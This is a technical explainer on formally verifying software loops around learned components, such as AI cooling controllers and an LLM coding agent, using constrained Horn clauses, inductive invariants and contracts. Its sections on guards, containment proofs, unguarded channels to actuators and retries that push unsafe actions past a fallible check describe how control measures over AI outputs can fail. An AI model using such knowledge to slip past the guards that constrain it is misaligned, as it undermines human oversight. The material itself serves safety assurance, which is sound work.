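# Proving safety of software control loops around learned components with constrained Horn clauses and inductive invariants

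## What is proved about a control loop that calls a learned component?

A control loop is a program that repeatedly reads the state of a system, decides what to do, and does it. Thermostats and autopilots have worked this way for decades. In a growing number of systems, the decision is made by a learned component, such as a neural network or language model, whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. The software around it is still ordinary code that engineers can read. With the right tools, they can also prove that the loop never enters a state its designers have declared unacceptable, however many times it runs.

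One way to prove such a theorem is largely automatic. The engineer writes the loop as logical implications called constrained Horn clauses, leaving the learned component as an unknown, and gives the clauses to a solver. The solver searches for an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and excludes every bad state. The method depends on such invariants, and a loop with two numbers is enough to show how they work.

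### The loop and its guard

Google's data-centre cooling is a well-documented physical case, described in Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot of thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks a combination and sends it to the data centre, where a local control system checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. This check is a guard, meaning a hand-written test that an output of the learned component must pass before the loop acts on it. Data centres increasingly use AI for cooling, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026).

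The software case is a coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the program that OpenAI wraps around its language models. The program assembles a prompt, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a shell command, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls. The program's guards are a sandbox around the shell tool and rules about when to ask the user for permission.

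In both cases, the learned component proposes an output and ordinary code determines how it is used. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller provides the performance, but its power to affect the physical system depends on a run-time check.

### A loop small enough to check by hand

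A state assigns a value to every variable that the loop carries from one iteration to the next. A transition is a pair of states, one before and one after a single step. Several transitions can start from the same state, because the learned component might return different outputs there. A state is reachable if some sequence of transitions leads to it from an initial state. A safety property is a statement that no reachable state is bad.

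The budget loop, which will serve as the running example, enforces a spending limit of 100. Its state has two numbers: s, the amount already spent, and r, the amount reserved for payments that are still pending. Both start at 0. Two kinds of step can occur, in any order and any number of times:

- Propose: the learned component outputs an amount a. If s + r + a ≤ 100, then r becomes r + a. Otherwise nothing changes.
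- Settle: s becomes s + r, and r becomes 0.

The bad states are those with s > 100. The comparison inside "propose" is the guard.

Payment systems for AI agents work roughly like the budget loop. In Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, which documents payment cards that software agents can use, each purchase first needs an authorisation and then settles, usually one or two days later. The loop settles exactly what it reserved, but one of Stripe's own examples has an authorisation for 75 dollars that settles at 92, and Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* warns that later tips and fees can carry a card past its limit. The loop's guard also reads current totals, while the same document warns that spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. A proof about the loop applies to a real card only to the extent that these two simplifications hold for that card.

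### Why more testing does not settle the matter

Running a control loop for a long time is the obvious way to gain confidence in it. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on past operating data and let it run the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre. They saw no violation of the safety limits in more than 2,000 hours of total operation. Sensors reported every two to five minutes, which gives roughly 24,000 to 60,000 readings. This is good evidence about that controller in those rooms under that year's server loads, but it does not cover load patterns that never came up or a retrained controller. On the team's smaller testbed, two rival learned controllers let temperatures exceed the limit.

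A more systematic approach replaces individual runs with a formula that covers all runs of a given length. It relies on an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a formula over integers, arrays and similar data can be made true. Let Init(x) stand for "x is an initial state", Tr(x, x′) for "one step leads from x to x′" and Bad(x) for "x is a bad state". Unrolling the loop k times gives

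Init(x₀) ∧ Tr(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Tr(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (Bad(x₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(xₖ)).

If the solver finds values that make this true, those values describe a run that reaches an unsafe state, and the engineer has a bug to fix. If no such values exist, one generally cannot tell whether the system is safe or k was too small (Rümmer, 2026, *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*).

A bug in the budget loop can take many steps to appear. Suppose a programmer forgets the pending payments and writes the guard as s + a ≤ 100, and each proposal is for at most 1. The loop can then accept 101 proposals of 1 in a row, because s stays at 0 until the next settlement, which raises it to 101. No shorter run reaches a bad state, because spending 101 takes at least 101 proposals and a settlement. Unrolling the loop for 101 steps therefore misses the bug, which first appears at step 102.

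Much of the work on neural network controllers assumes a bound of this kind. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for instance, includes a time horizon of T steps in its definition of the system to be verified. This is enough for a manoeuvre that ends after T steps, but a spending limit or a cooling system has no natural last step, so a proof up to T leaves later steps uncovered.

### Inductive invariants

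The way out is to stop following runs and look for a condition that no single step can break. Call the condition Inv. It is an inductive invariant that proves safety if it meets three requirements, which Rümmer calls initiation, consecution and sufficiency:

1. Initiation: Init(x) → Inv(x). Every initial state satisfies the condition.
2. Consecution: Inv(x) ∧ Tr(x, x′) → Inv(x′). A step from a state that satisfies the condition leads to another state that satisfies it.
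3. Sufficiency: Inv(x) ∧ Bad(x) → false. No bad state satisfies the condition.

The first two requirements prove, by induction on the number of steps, that the condition holds in every reachable state. It holds after zero steps, and if it holds after n steps, it also holds after n + 1. The third requirement then ensures that no reachable state is bad. Each of the three formulas involves at most one step, so a finite check can cover runs of every length.

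Rybalchenko (2014), in *(Quantified) Horn Constraint Solving for Program Verification and Synthesis*, poses the safety question as whether some relation inv makes the three implications true. In principle, a safe system always has such a relation, because the set of reachable states qualifies. *Property Directed Reachability with Extended Resolution* (2025) accordingly treats "safe" and "has a safe inductive invariant" as equivalent. In practice, a person or program still has to find a formula for the invariant.

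The safety property s ≤ 100 is true of every reachable state of the budget loop, but it fails consecution, so this natural first guess is not an inductive invariant. The state s = 100, r = 5 satisfies the property, but a settlement then moves the 5 from r to s and gives s = 105.

*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, defines such a state as a counterexample to induction. It points out that if the property holds in every reachable state, every counterexample to induction must be unreachable, since otherwise one more step would violate the property. The state here, s = 100 with 5 pending, is unreachable because the guard never admits a proposal that would take s + r above 100, so it does not indicate a bug. But consecution must hold for every state that satisfies the candidate, reachable or not, and "s ≤ 100" does not restrict r, so the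 property is true but too weak to prove by induction on its own.

This is common in program verification. Rümmer's example is a program that computes Fibonacci numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair (a, b) with (b, a + b), starting from (0, 1). Although a is never negative, a ≥ 0 alone is not inductive, because the pair (0, −1), which the program never reaches, satisfies it and would make the next value of a −1. Adding the condition b ≥ 0 makes the invariant inductive.

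The budget loop needs the same sort of repair. Adding a second clause, about the pending payments, gives s ≤ 100 and s + r ≤ 100.

- At the start both numbers are 0, so both inequalities hold.
- If the guard accepts a proposal, s does not change, so s ≤ 100 still holds. The new total is s + r + a, and the guard has just established that this is at most 100.
- If the guard rejects a proposal, the state stays as it was.
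- After a settlement the new s is the old s + r, which was at most 100 by the second inequality. The new r is 0, so the new total is that same number.
- A state with s ≤ 100 does not have s > 100, so no bad state satisfies the condition.

This completes the proof for every number of steps. An SMT solver can do the same check automatically. For consecution, it searches for values of s, r and a that satisfy the condition before a step and violate it afterwards, and none exist.

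The condition s + r ≤ 100 is not enough by itself, because the rules allow the learned component to propose a negative amount, such as a refund. For example, the state with s = 105 and r = −10 satisfies the condition but is bad. If the rules required r ≥ 0, then "r ≥ 0 and s + r ≤ 100" would work equally well. A system can have several inductive invariants, as *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) illustrates with a different toy example, and any one that excludes the bad states is enough to prove safety.

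With two variables, a person can guess the missing clause. Rümmer compares the general task to finding the right induction hypothesis in a mathematical proof, which is known to be difficult. IC3-style solvers are designed to automate this task, and they work from failed consecution checks like the one above. D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues (2017), in *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts*, observe that such a failure naturally gives a pair of states, where an invariant that includes the first must also include the second. In the budget loop, the second state, s = 105, is bad, so the invariant has to exclude the first, which a condition on s + r does.

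### What the proof takes from the learned component

The only fact the argument used about a is that the guard had compared s + r + a with 100. The five checks would therefore be the same whether a was a careful forecast, a random draw or an attempt to overspend.

The proof covers the loop and uses an assumption in place of the learned component. This division has a practical reason. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) notes that tools for analysing program code reveal nothing useful about a language model's output, because that output depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the state of the decoding process. Those tools do work on the scripts around the model.

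Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply this division to PocketFlow, a small framework for building language-model agents. They represent the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted type, and prove that the framework obeys its policy whichever action is returned. The proof does not rely on trusting the model, its prompts or its training. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, rather than Horn clauses, but they treat the learned component the same way as in the budget loop.

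One advantage of this arrangement is that the proof still holds when the model changes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, describe the goal as a safety case for the gate, so that engineers can retrain or replace whatever generates the proposals without redoing the argument. They show that having a gate is not enough. One further condition is that the generator has no other channel to the actuator, which needs checking in each system. In Codex, for example, the sandbox covers the built-in shell tool, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

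Retries weaken a guard that can make mistakes. Wan and colleagues consider a statistical test that admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the generator may retry after each rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that some unsafe action gets through rises to 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The guard in the budget loop uses exact arithmetic, so it admits no unsafe action however many times the generator retries, provided that the values of s and r it reads are correct.

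Assuming so little about the component limits what one can prove. The safety property holds even if the component spends the whole 100 on the wrong goods, or proposes 1,000 every time and never buys anything. Some loops are safe only if the component's output is roughly right, for example when it estimates a cost that the guard cannot check. The proof must then assume a contract, which is a stated condition relating the component's outputs to its inputs, and someone must separately establish that the component meets it.

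## How is the loop written as constrained Horn clauses?

Initiation, consecution and sufficiency are three implications that share one unknown, the invariant. A constrained Horn clause (CHC) is the general form of such an implication:

∀x. φ ∧ P₁(t₁) ∧ … ∧ Pₙ(tₙ) → H

The constraint φ is an ordinary formula over numbers, arrays or similar data, such as s > 100. Each P is an uninterpreted relation, a symbol whose meaning is left to the solver, and each t lists the relation's arguments. The conclusion H is either another uninterpreted relation with its arguments or the constant false. The quantifier covers every variable in the clause, and most authors leave it out.

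Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*, calls a clause a fact if it has no uninterpreted relation on the left and one on the right, and a query if it ends in false. Facts describe where a program can start, and queries describe what must never happen. The remaining clauses, called inductive clauses, have relations on both sides and describe steps. A clause is linear if it has at most one uninterpreted relation on the left, and nonlinear otherwise.

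### The budget loop in five clauses

The budget loop needs a single relation, Inv(s, r), and five linear clauses:

- Start: s = 0 ∧ r = 0 → Inv(s, r)
- Accept: Inv(s, r) ∧ s + r + a ≤ 100 → Inv(s, r + a)
- Reject: Inv(s, r) ∧ s + r + a > 100 → Inv(s, r)
- Settle: Inv(s, r) → Inv(s + r, 0)
- Limit: Inv(s, r) ∧ s > 100 → false

Start is a fact, Limit is a query, and the other three are inductive. Because the clauses must hold for all values of a, they cover every amount that the learned component could propose. Verification engineers call this a havoc: they let a value be anything its type allows. (A second relation can stand for the component instead, as the next section explains.)

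Solving the clauses means finding a formula for Inv that makes all five true. Substituting the known invariant, s ≤ 100 ∧ s + r ≤ 100, turns the five checks from the previous section into formulas:

| Clause | After substitution |
|---|---|
| Start | s = 0 ∧ r = 0 → s ≤ 100 ∧ s + r ≤ 100 |
| Accept | s ≤ 100 ∧ s + r ≤ 100 ∧ s + r + a ≤ 100 → s ≤ 100 ∧ s + (r + a) ≤ 100 |
| Reject | s ≤ 100 ∧ s + r ≤ 100 ∧ s + r + a > 100 → s ≤ 100 ∧ s + r ≤ 100 |
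| Settle | s ≤ 100 ∧ s + r ≤ 100 → s + r ≤ 100 ∧ (s + r) + 0 ≤ 100 |
| Limit | s ≤ 100 ∧ s + r ≤ 100 ∧ s > 100 → false |

No unknown relation remains, so each row is a plain formula of linear integer arithmetic, and an SMT solver can decide it. Finding a solution is much harder than checking one. De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Transformation of Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification*, note that the satisfiability of CHCs is undecidable, so every solver will sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever. But an engineer who gets a solution need not trust the solver that found it, because a different tool can repeat the check. The annual solver competition, CHC-COMP (2025), introduced a trial track that checks entrants' solutions this way.

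### What "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" mean

A set of clauses is satisfiable if some choice of relations makes every clause true. For a control loop, that choice is an inductive invariant, so "satisfiable" means safe. It meant the opposite in the bounded unrolling of the previous section, where the solver searched for states rather than a relation, and a satisfying assignment was a run into a bad state.

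Some tools report the answer the other way round. *Program Verification as Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Bjørner, McMillan and Rybalchenko, 2012) describes an input format for the solver Z3 in which the user states rules and then poses a query. Z3 reports whether the rules can derive the query, so "unsatisfiable" means safe in that format.

Without the queries, the clauses always have a solution, and De Angelis and colleagues explain that one solution is the smallest, meaning that every other solution contains it. For a loop, the smallest solution is the set of reachable states. The full set of clauses is satisfiable exactly when this solution also satisfies the queries.

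The clauses for the budget loop have only one solution. The loop can reach any state with s ≤ 100 and s + r ≤ 100 in three steps, by proposing s, settling it, and then proposing r, so every solution must include all of these states. No solution can include any other state, because a state with s > 100 violates Limit, and one with s + r > 100 violates it after a settlement.

A solver also has to express its solution in the language of the constraints. Suppose a function adds up the integers from 1 to n, and the property is that the result is at least n. The exact relation between input and output involves n(n + 1)/2, which multiplies n by n + 1 and so lies outside linear arithmetic. Bjørner and colleagues give a coarser relation that is enough to prove the property: the result is at least 0 and at least n. For some safe programs, the clauses are satisfiable but have no solution that the solver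 can express, so it cannot prove them safe.

When the clauses are unsatisfiable, there is a finite derivation of false. The buggy guard s + a ≤ 100, which omits the pending payments, allows one with five lines. Start gives Inv(0, 0). Accept with a = 100 gives Inv(0, 100), and Accept with a = 1 gives Inv(0, 101). Settle gives Inv(101, 0), and Limit gives false. An engineer can read these lines as a failing run. Derivations can be much longer. If each proposal is at most 1, the shortest has 104 lines. Jiang discusses a competition benchmark whose derivation goes through 1,000 iterations of a loop.

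If a derivation exists, a program that can decide the constraints will, in principle, eventually find it by enumeration. No procedure is guaranteed to find an invariant whenever one exists.

### From assertions on paper to a common format

Gurfinkel, Kahsai and Navas, in *Algorithmic Logic-Based Verification*, trace the idea of proving a program through intermediate conditions to Alan Turing. In 1949 he proposed that a programmer attach definite assertions to a routine and check each one separately. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned this into a logic in the late 1960s. Its basic statement, {P} c {Q}, means that if P holds before the command c, then Q holds after it. In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra added rules for calculating the weakest condition that must hold before c for Q to hold after it. The calculation is mechanical except at loops, where someone has to supply the invariant.

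Even two commands in a row need an intermediate condition. To prove {P} c₁; c₂ {R}, one needs a Q that holds between them:

- P(x) ∧ c₁(x, x′) → Q(x′)
- Q(x) ∧ c₂(x, x′) → R(x′)

Traditionally, the user writes Q and a tool checks both lines. Bjørner and colleagues observed that if Q is left unknown, the same two lines are Horn clauses. They also observed that loops, procedure calls, concurrent processes and some type systems all produce clauses of this kind. They proposed the clauses as a common exchange format, so that experts in a programming language could write translators and experts in search could write solvers.

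The division makes it easy to change the style of proof. Rybalchenko shows that we can also encode the safety question backwards, with an unknown relation that contains every bad state and every state that can lead to one. The same solver handles both versions. For the budget loop, the backward relation is s > 100 ∨ s + r > 100, the negation of the invariant.

Logic programmers began using these formulas in the 1980s, calling them constraint logic programs. According to Gurfinkel, Kahsai and Navas, interest revived because new SMT-based techniques could handle recursive clauses that older systems could not. A workshop on Horn clauses for verification has met every year since 2014 (De Angelis and Frohn, 2025, *Proceedings of the 12th Workshop on Horn Clauses for Verification and Synthesis*). Translators now exist for C, Java, Rust and Solidity, the language of many blockchain contracts.

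### What real code adds

The five clauses look at the budget loop only when it is between steps. Real code has many places where execution can be. The standard treatment, described in *An encoding of array verification problems into array-free Horn clauses* (2015), gives each of them its own relation and each possible move between them its own clause. Suppose the loop has a point Top, where it starts an iteration, and a point Ask, where it has just received a proposal. "Propose" then becomes three clauses:

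- Top(s, r) → Ask(s, r, a)
- Ask(s, r, a) ∧ s + r + a ≤ 100 → Top(s, r + a)
- Ask(s, r, a) ∧ s + r + a > 100 → Top(s, r)

The old invariant works for both relations. A translator can also merge straight-line code so that only the tops of loops keep a relation, which is how Accept and Reject arise. Gurfinkel, Kahsai and colleagues offer both styles in *The SeaHorn Verification Framework*. They find that the merged style is often more efficient, while the more detailed, unmerged style is useful for studying a proof or counterexample closely. In either style, each relation must include every variable that later code might read, so large programs produce relations with long argument lists.

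A nested loop adds a relation for its own top. Suppose the budget loop settles payments one unit at a time, through an inner loop with the relation Pay:

- Top(s, r) → Pay(s, r)
- Pay(s, r) ∧ r > 0 → Pay(s + 1, r − 1)
- Pay(s, r) ∧ r ≤ 0 → Top(s + r, 0)

The solver now has to find Top and Pay together, since each depends on the other. There should be a second query, Pay(s, r) ∧ s > 100 → false, because a violation of the limit in the middle of a settlement could otherwise go undetected. Here s ≤ 100 ∧ s + r ≤ 100 also works for the inner loop. If r > 0, then s is at most 99, so adding 1 keeps s within the limit.

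Procedures are where nonlinear clauses come from. Suppose the programmer moves the guard into a function that takes s, r and a and returns the new value of r. The relation Adm(s, r, a, r′) summarises what the function can do:

- s + r + a ≤ 100 → Adm(s, r, a, r + a)
- s + r + a > 100 → Adm(s, r, a, r)
- Inv(s, r) ∧ Adm(s, r, a, r′) → Inv(s, r′)

The last clause has two unknown relations on the left, one for the caller's state and one for the function's behaviour. A derivation can therefore branch, with one branch showing how the loop reached the state and the other how the function produced its result. As a summary of the function, "s + r′ ≤ 100 or r′ = r" is enough for the proof of the loop.

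The alternative is to copy the function's body into every place that calls it, which can make the program exponentially larger. Gurfinkel and colleagues compared the two on mnav, an open-source autopilot with 160,000 lines of code. The whole analysis took 764 seconds with everything copied in, and 287 seconds with a version that kept procedures and copied each at most once.

### Integers, bit-vectors or arrays

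The clauses so far use mathematical integers, which never overflow. Program variables usually have a fixed width and can overflow, which can undermine a proof. Suppose the budget loop stores its numbers in 8 bits, with a range of −128 to 127, and they wrap around. The loop has spent 100 and has nothing pending when the component proposes another 100. The guard computes 100 + 0 + 100, gets −56 instead of 200, and accepts the proposal. After settlement, s is −56, although the loop has paid out 200.

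A solver that models 8-bit numbers exactly would still report this loop as safe. Wrapped addition gives the same result however the terms are grouped, so the old invariant satisfies all five clauses and s never exceeds 100. But s no longer equals the amount spent, and the query is only about s.

Suppose the programmer instead writes the guard as a ≤ 100 − s − r, which is equivalent over the integers. In 8-bit arithmetic, proposals of −27 and then −102 take r to −129, which wraps to 127. A settlement then makes s = 127. This time the clauses are unsatisfiable and the solver can report the bug. A proof over mathematical integers would miss both problems.

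One remedy is to keep the integers and add queries for overflow, so the solver must also prove that every sum stays in range. SeaHorn has such a check built in for signed numbers. The budget loop would fail this check until the programmer bounded the proposals and the total pending refunds.

Many proofs idealise the numbers. *Invariant stream generators using automatic abstract transformers based on a decidable logic* (2012) notes that Kind, a verifier for embedded control programs, treats numeric types as having infinite precision. One reason is tool support. At CHC-COMP in 2025, nine tools entered the track for linear clauses over integers, four entered the track for real numbers, and three entered the track for bit-vectors, which model fixed-width numbers exactly. There was no track for the floating-point numbers that many controllers use.

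Constraints that multiply two variables together are another limit. De Angelis and colleagues point out that such constraints are undecidable over the integers, though they are decidable over the reals.

Arrays represent tables and memory that the program accesses through pointers, for instance when it keeps one budget per customer. SeaHorn lets the user choose among three levels of detail: numbers only, numbers and pointers, or numbers, pointers and the contents of memory, which it models as a collection of arrays. More detail slows solving, but with less detail the clauses allow a value read from memory to be anything, which may make it impossible to prove that a safe program is safe.

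### Translators for C programs

SeaHorn starts from LLVM bitcode, a compiler intermediate language. Its main case study checked for buffer overflows in two autopilots, mnav and the 20,000-line paparazzi. The tool inserted a check wherever the code might read or write outside a buffer, up to 815 checks in mnav and 684 in paparazzi, and proved that none could fail. Mnav required the most detailed memory model, and its fastest run took 153 seconds, with a second analysis supplying simple numerical bounds to the solver. Gurfinkel and colleagues believed this was the first such proof for mnav. For comparison, they ran a NASA analyser, which left warnings on 5 to 8% of the checks.

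This is strong evidence that the encoding scales to real control software, but the absence of buffer overflows is a modest property. It doesn't guarantee that an autopilot will keep the aircraft clear of the ground. A proof about altitude would need invariants that relate the program's variables to the aircraft's physical state.

Newer translators take the same approach. In *Hornix*, Blicha, Kofroň and Glitta (2026) translate C through LLVM into clauses for any of three solvers, but they describe the tool as early-stage and limited to integer programs. *Verification of LLVM bit-code via a system of Constrained Horn Clauses* (2025), the master's thesis that introduced Hornix, reports many successful proofs and many timeouts. Ernst's *Korn* pairs Horn solvers with random testing, which takes little compute and can be very effective at finding counterexamples.

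### Translators for cyclic controllers

Embedded controllers are often written in languages built around a repeating cycle, which suit Horn clauses better than C does. A program in Lustre, for example, recomputes its outputs at every tick of a clock and can refer to values from the previous tick. *Synthesizing Modular Invariants for Synchronous Code* (Garoche, Gurfinkel and Kahsai, 2014) translates each component of a Lustre program into two relations. One describes the component's first tick, and the other relates its inputs, outputs, old memory and new memory at every later tick. A main relation serves as Inv.

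The example has two counters that should both signal on the third of every four ticks. One stores two Boolean values and the other an integer. The query is whether the outputs can ever differ. Z3 proved that they cannot and produced a separate invariant for each component, including that the integer stays between 0 and 3.

Many controllers also have modes, such as "engaged" and "disengaged" in a car's cruise control, which engineers draw as nested state machines. Older translators flattened these into plain equations. Garoche, Kahsai and Thirioux (2016), in *Hierarchical State Machines as Modular Horn Clauses*, explain that the flattened version has combinations of values that match no state of the original machine. The program never reaches these combinations, but the solver has to rule them out because they are counterexamples to induction. Garoche et al. instead keep a separate relation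 for each mode. They used this translation to prove that a third version of the counter, written as a state machine, agrees with the other two, and left larger industrial models to future work.

Engineers more often draw controllers in Simulink, a graphical modelling tool. CoCoSim translates Simulink models into Lustre and passes them to Zustre, which uses Horn clauses, or to one of two other verifiers. If a property fails, the engineer can replay the counterexample in Simulink. The talk *CoCoSim an automated analysis framework for Simulink/Stateflow* describes translating only the discrete-time part of a model, which is the controller and not the physics around it. Its abstract lists trials on a NASA model of a transport aircraft, the Space Shuttle's attitude and orbit control, and a French satellite. Because CoCoSim can use any of three verifiers, these trials are better evidence for the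 translation than for Horn-clause solving.

Programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run factory equipment, also work in cycles. In each cycle, they read their inputs, run the program once and write their outputs, so the same pattern of a first-cycle relation and a step relation fits them directly.

### What the translation has to preserve

A proof about the clauses applies to the program only if every step the program can take has a matching clause. The clauses may also allow steps the program cannot take, which can cause false alarms but does not invalidate a proof. Leaving out a step can make an unsafe program appear safe, because each clause constrains the invariant and dropping one makes a solution easier to find. For example, if a translator left out Settle, s would stay at 0 forever, and the formula s = 0 would satisfy the remaining clauses even with the buggy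 guard.

Garoche and colleagues state a theorem that a Lustre program and its clauses match step for step in both directions, and they sketch a proof for a simplified form of the language. Properties must also be translated, and the evidence that their translation is correct can be weaker. *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis* describes a tool that turns structured English requirements into formal ones, and its developers rely on extensive automated testing to show that the meaning is preserved.

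SeaHorn analyses a C program's bitcode after optimisation. This bitcode is closer than the source code to what runs, but it is still not the machine code. C also leaves some behaviour undefined, such as reading a variable that has no value yet. A verifier would treat that value as arbitrary, but a compiler may choose whichever value lets it delete the most code. SeaHorn gives such variables explicit arbitrary values before optimising, so that the compiler treats them as arbitrary too.

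The translator also has to choose correctly which operations to treat as a single step. Accept treats the comparison and the update of r as one indivisible step. Suppose the real code reads r = 60, accepts a proposal of 40, and then writes r = 100, but a settlement happens just before the write. The settlement moves 60 into s, the write counts the same 60 again in r, and the next settlement brings s to 160. The five clauses cannot produce this run. To expose the bug, the translator has to add a program point between the comparison and the write, with a clause that lets a settlement happen there.

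## What does the proof assume when the learned component is left uninterpreted?

The proof for the budget loop assumes nothing about the learned component, because the loop's guard tests the same amount that the loop then spends. A scheduler for computing jobs has no such guard, because nobody knows what resources a job will use until it has run. Its proof therefore needs a contract on the learned component's estimates, and it is easy to omit or misstate that contract in a way that makes the proof worthless.

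### The estimate loop

The estimate loop stores one number, the amount s spent so far, which starts at 0 and must not exceed 100. Each job has a true cost c ≥ 0, known only after the job runs. Before each job, the learned component takes a description of the job and outputs an estimate e of its cost. If s + e ≤ 100, the loop runs the job and adds c to s. Otherwise, it skips the job.

Let M(c, e) mean "the component may answer e for a job whose true cost is c". The component never sees c. M only records which costs and estimates can occur together. Three clauses describe the loop:

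- Start: s = 0 → Inv(s)
- Run: Inv(s) ∧ M(c, e) ∧ c ≥ 0 ∧ s + e ≤ 100 → Inv(s + c)
- Limit: Inv(s) ∧ s > 100 → false

Skipping a job leaves s unchanged, so it needs no clause. Inv and M are both uninterpreted relations, and the solver's result depends on which clauses the engineer adds about M.

If the engineer adds nothing, the solver can make M empty, as if the component never returned an output. The left side of Run then never holds, the formula s = 0 satisfies Start and Limit, and the solver reports "safe". It would also report "safe" if the programmer had forgotten the guard.

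Suppose the engineer instead adds the clause true → M(c, e), a havoc. Every cost can now occur with every estimate, and the loop is unsafe after one job. With c = 101 and e = 0, the guard compares 0 + 0 with 100 and lets the job run, which raises s to 101. The unsafe verdict is correct because a component that can badly underestimate a cost can break the limit.

Finally, suppose the engineer adds the clause 0 ≤ c ≤ e → M(c, e). This contract describes a component that never underestimates. The solver can now take M(c, e) to be 0 ≤ c ≤ e and Inv(s) to be s ≤ 100. If a job runs, then s + c ≤ s + e ≤ 100, so the limit still holds afterwards. The safety property is inductive on its own here, unlike in the budget loop.

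### Why the solver can leave the component with no behaviour

The empty M is a vacuous solution, meaning one that satisfies the clauses only by giving the learned component, or a step of the loop, no possible behaviour. The error is in the model rather than the solver, since the clauses do have this solution.

For the estimate loop, the solver checks whether some M and some Inv together make every clause true. Finding one Inv is enough, because Inv is the proof. But M describes the component, whose behavior the solver does not control, so the engineer needs a proof for every M the component might have, not just for one that the solver finds.

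Marescotti, Otoni and colleagues, in *Accurate Smart Contract Verification through Direct Modelling*, build the smallest solution of a set of clauses in rounds, which shows why M is empty. Every relation starts empty, and each round adds whatever some clause derives from the relations' current contents, until nothing new appears. A relation that is never on the right of a clause therefore stays empty. Run has M only on its left, so it never adds a pair to M.

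A clause with M on the right forces M to include certain pairs. If K is the contract, the single clause K(c, e) → M(c, e) is enough to cover every component that meets it. Any solution must then work for an M that contains all of K, and a component that meets the contract produces only pairs in K. Removing the pairs it doesn't produce from M can only make Run apply less often, so the same Inv still works for that component. If the solver picks an M larger than K, the proof covers more components than the engineer asked for. Havoc is the case where K is "true".

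Solvers do return vacuous solutions in practice. *Specification Synthesis with Constrained Horn Clauses* (Prabhu, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2021) gives a program that starts with x = 19, repeatedly adds the result of an unknown function f to x, and then asserts that the result of another unknown function g is at least x. Spacer, the IC3-style CHC solver inside Z3, solved the clauses by making both f and g empty. A useful solution would have been that f returns at most 0 and g returns at least 19.

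Prabhu and colleagues call a solution vacuous if it makes some relation empty, or if the left side of some clause other than a query can never hold. Adding conditions such as "M contains at least one pair" and "Run can apply at least once" can rule this out. These conditions assert that something exists, which a Horn clause cannot do, and few CHC solvers support them. HornSpec, the tool from the same paper, supports them and also computes contracts. *Maximal Specification Synthesis* (Albarghouthi, Dillig and Gurfinkel, 2016) describes computing contracts as finding the fewest assumptions about unknown procedures that make a program correct.

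A "safe" verdict can be meaningless even when the solution is not vacuous. If no clause defines M, the solver may choose an M that contains only the pair (0, 0). Then M is not empty and Run can apply, but the solution assumes that every job is free. Any M the solver chooses is an assumption about the component, and someone has to check that the component satisfies it.

An ordinary CHC solver can still expose these errors if the engineer gives it a query that should return "unsafe". In the estimate loop, the engineer can replace Limit with Inv(s) ∧ s > 0 → false, which states that the loop never spends anything. Under the contract, a job with c = e = 1 immediately violates this, so the solver should return "unsafe". If it returns "safe", either M has no defining clause or the contract is so strict that no paid job can ever run, as would happen if the engineer mistakenly required e > 100.

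*SMTChecker and Formal Verification* demonstrates the same technique. It is the manual for SolCMC (formerly SMTChecker), a model checker that comes with the Solidity compiler and translates blockchain programs into Horn clauses. In the manual's example, a robot on a grid starts at (0, 0) and can move only diagonally. The user asserts that the robot can never reach (2, 4), and the tool finds four moves that take it there.

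Tools can also introduce vacuity without the user's knowledge. *The Methods Block*, in Certora's documentation for another verifier of blockchain programs, describes an option that assumes a call goes to one of the programs the user has supplied. Older versions of the verifier could give vacuous results if none of those programs had the called method. Since version 7.7.0, the verifier first checks that the method exists.

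### How much havoc and contracts assume

Havoc assumes the least about the learned component. Adding true → M(c, e) has the same effect as deleting M(c, e) from Run and letting e be any number. The budget loop's clauses treated the proposed amount a this way. Moon and Varshney's containment proof for a language-model framework makes the same assumption.

But a havoc covers only the values its type allows, so the engineer must choose the type carefully. If e ranges over the integers, the proof does not cover a language model that replies "about forty", sends two numbers, or sends nothing. Certora's loosest summary of a method's result, NONDET, does not even assume that the method returns the right number of values. In the estimate loop, the engineer could add a special value for "no usable answer" and a clause for what the loop does with it. Otherwise the proof depends on a parser that turns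 every reply into an integer or rejects it.

A contract for the learned component assumes more than leaving it uninterpreted does, and it matters whether any code enforces the contract. Solidity's "require" and "assert" statements show the difference. According to the Solidity documentation, SolCMC assumes the condition in a "require" and tries to prove the condition in an "assert". A "require" is a guard in this report's terms, and it is harmless to assume its condition because the program also tests it at run time. *A Solicitous Approach to Smart Contract Verification*, by Otoni, Marescotti and colleagues, explains that the program undoes the whole transaction if the test fails.

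No such test enforces the contract c ≤ e, because c is known only after the loop has spent the money. If the scheduler could stop a job the moment its cost reached e, the code would enforce the contract and the proof would need no assumption about the component. Where that is impossible, the "safe" verdict is conditional on the component never underestimating a job's cost.

### Asking the component twice

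M is a relation, so it may contain several estimates for the same job. This matters only if the loop queries the component more than once for the same job.

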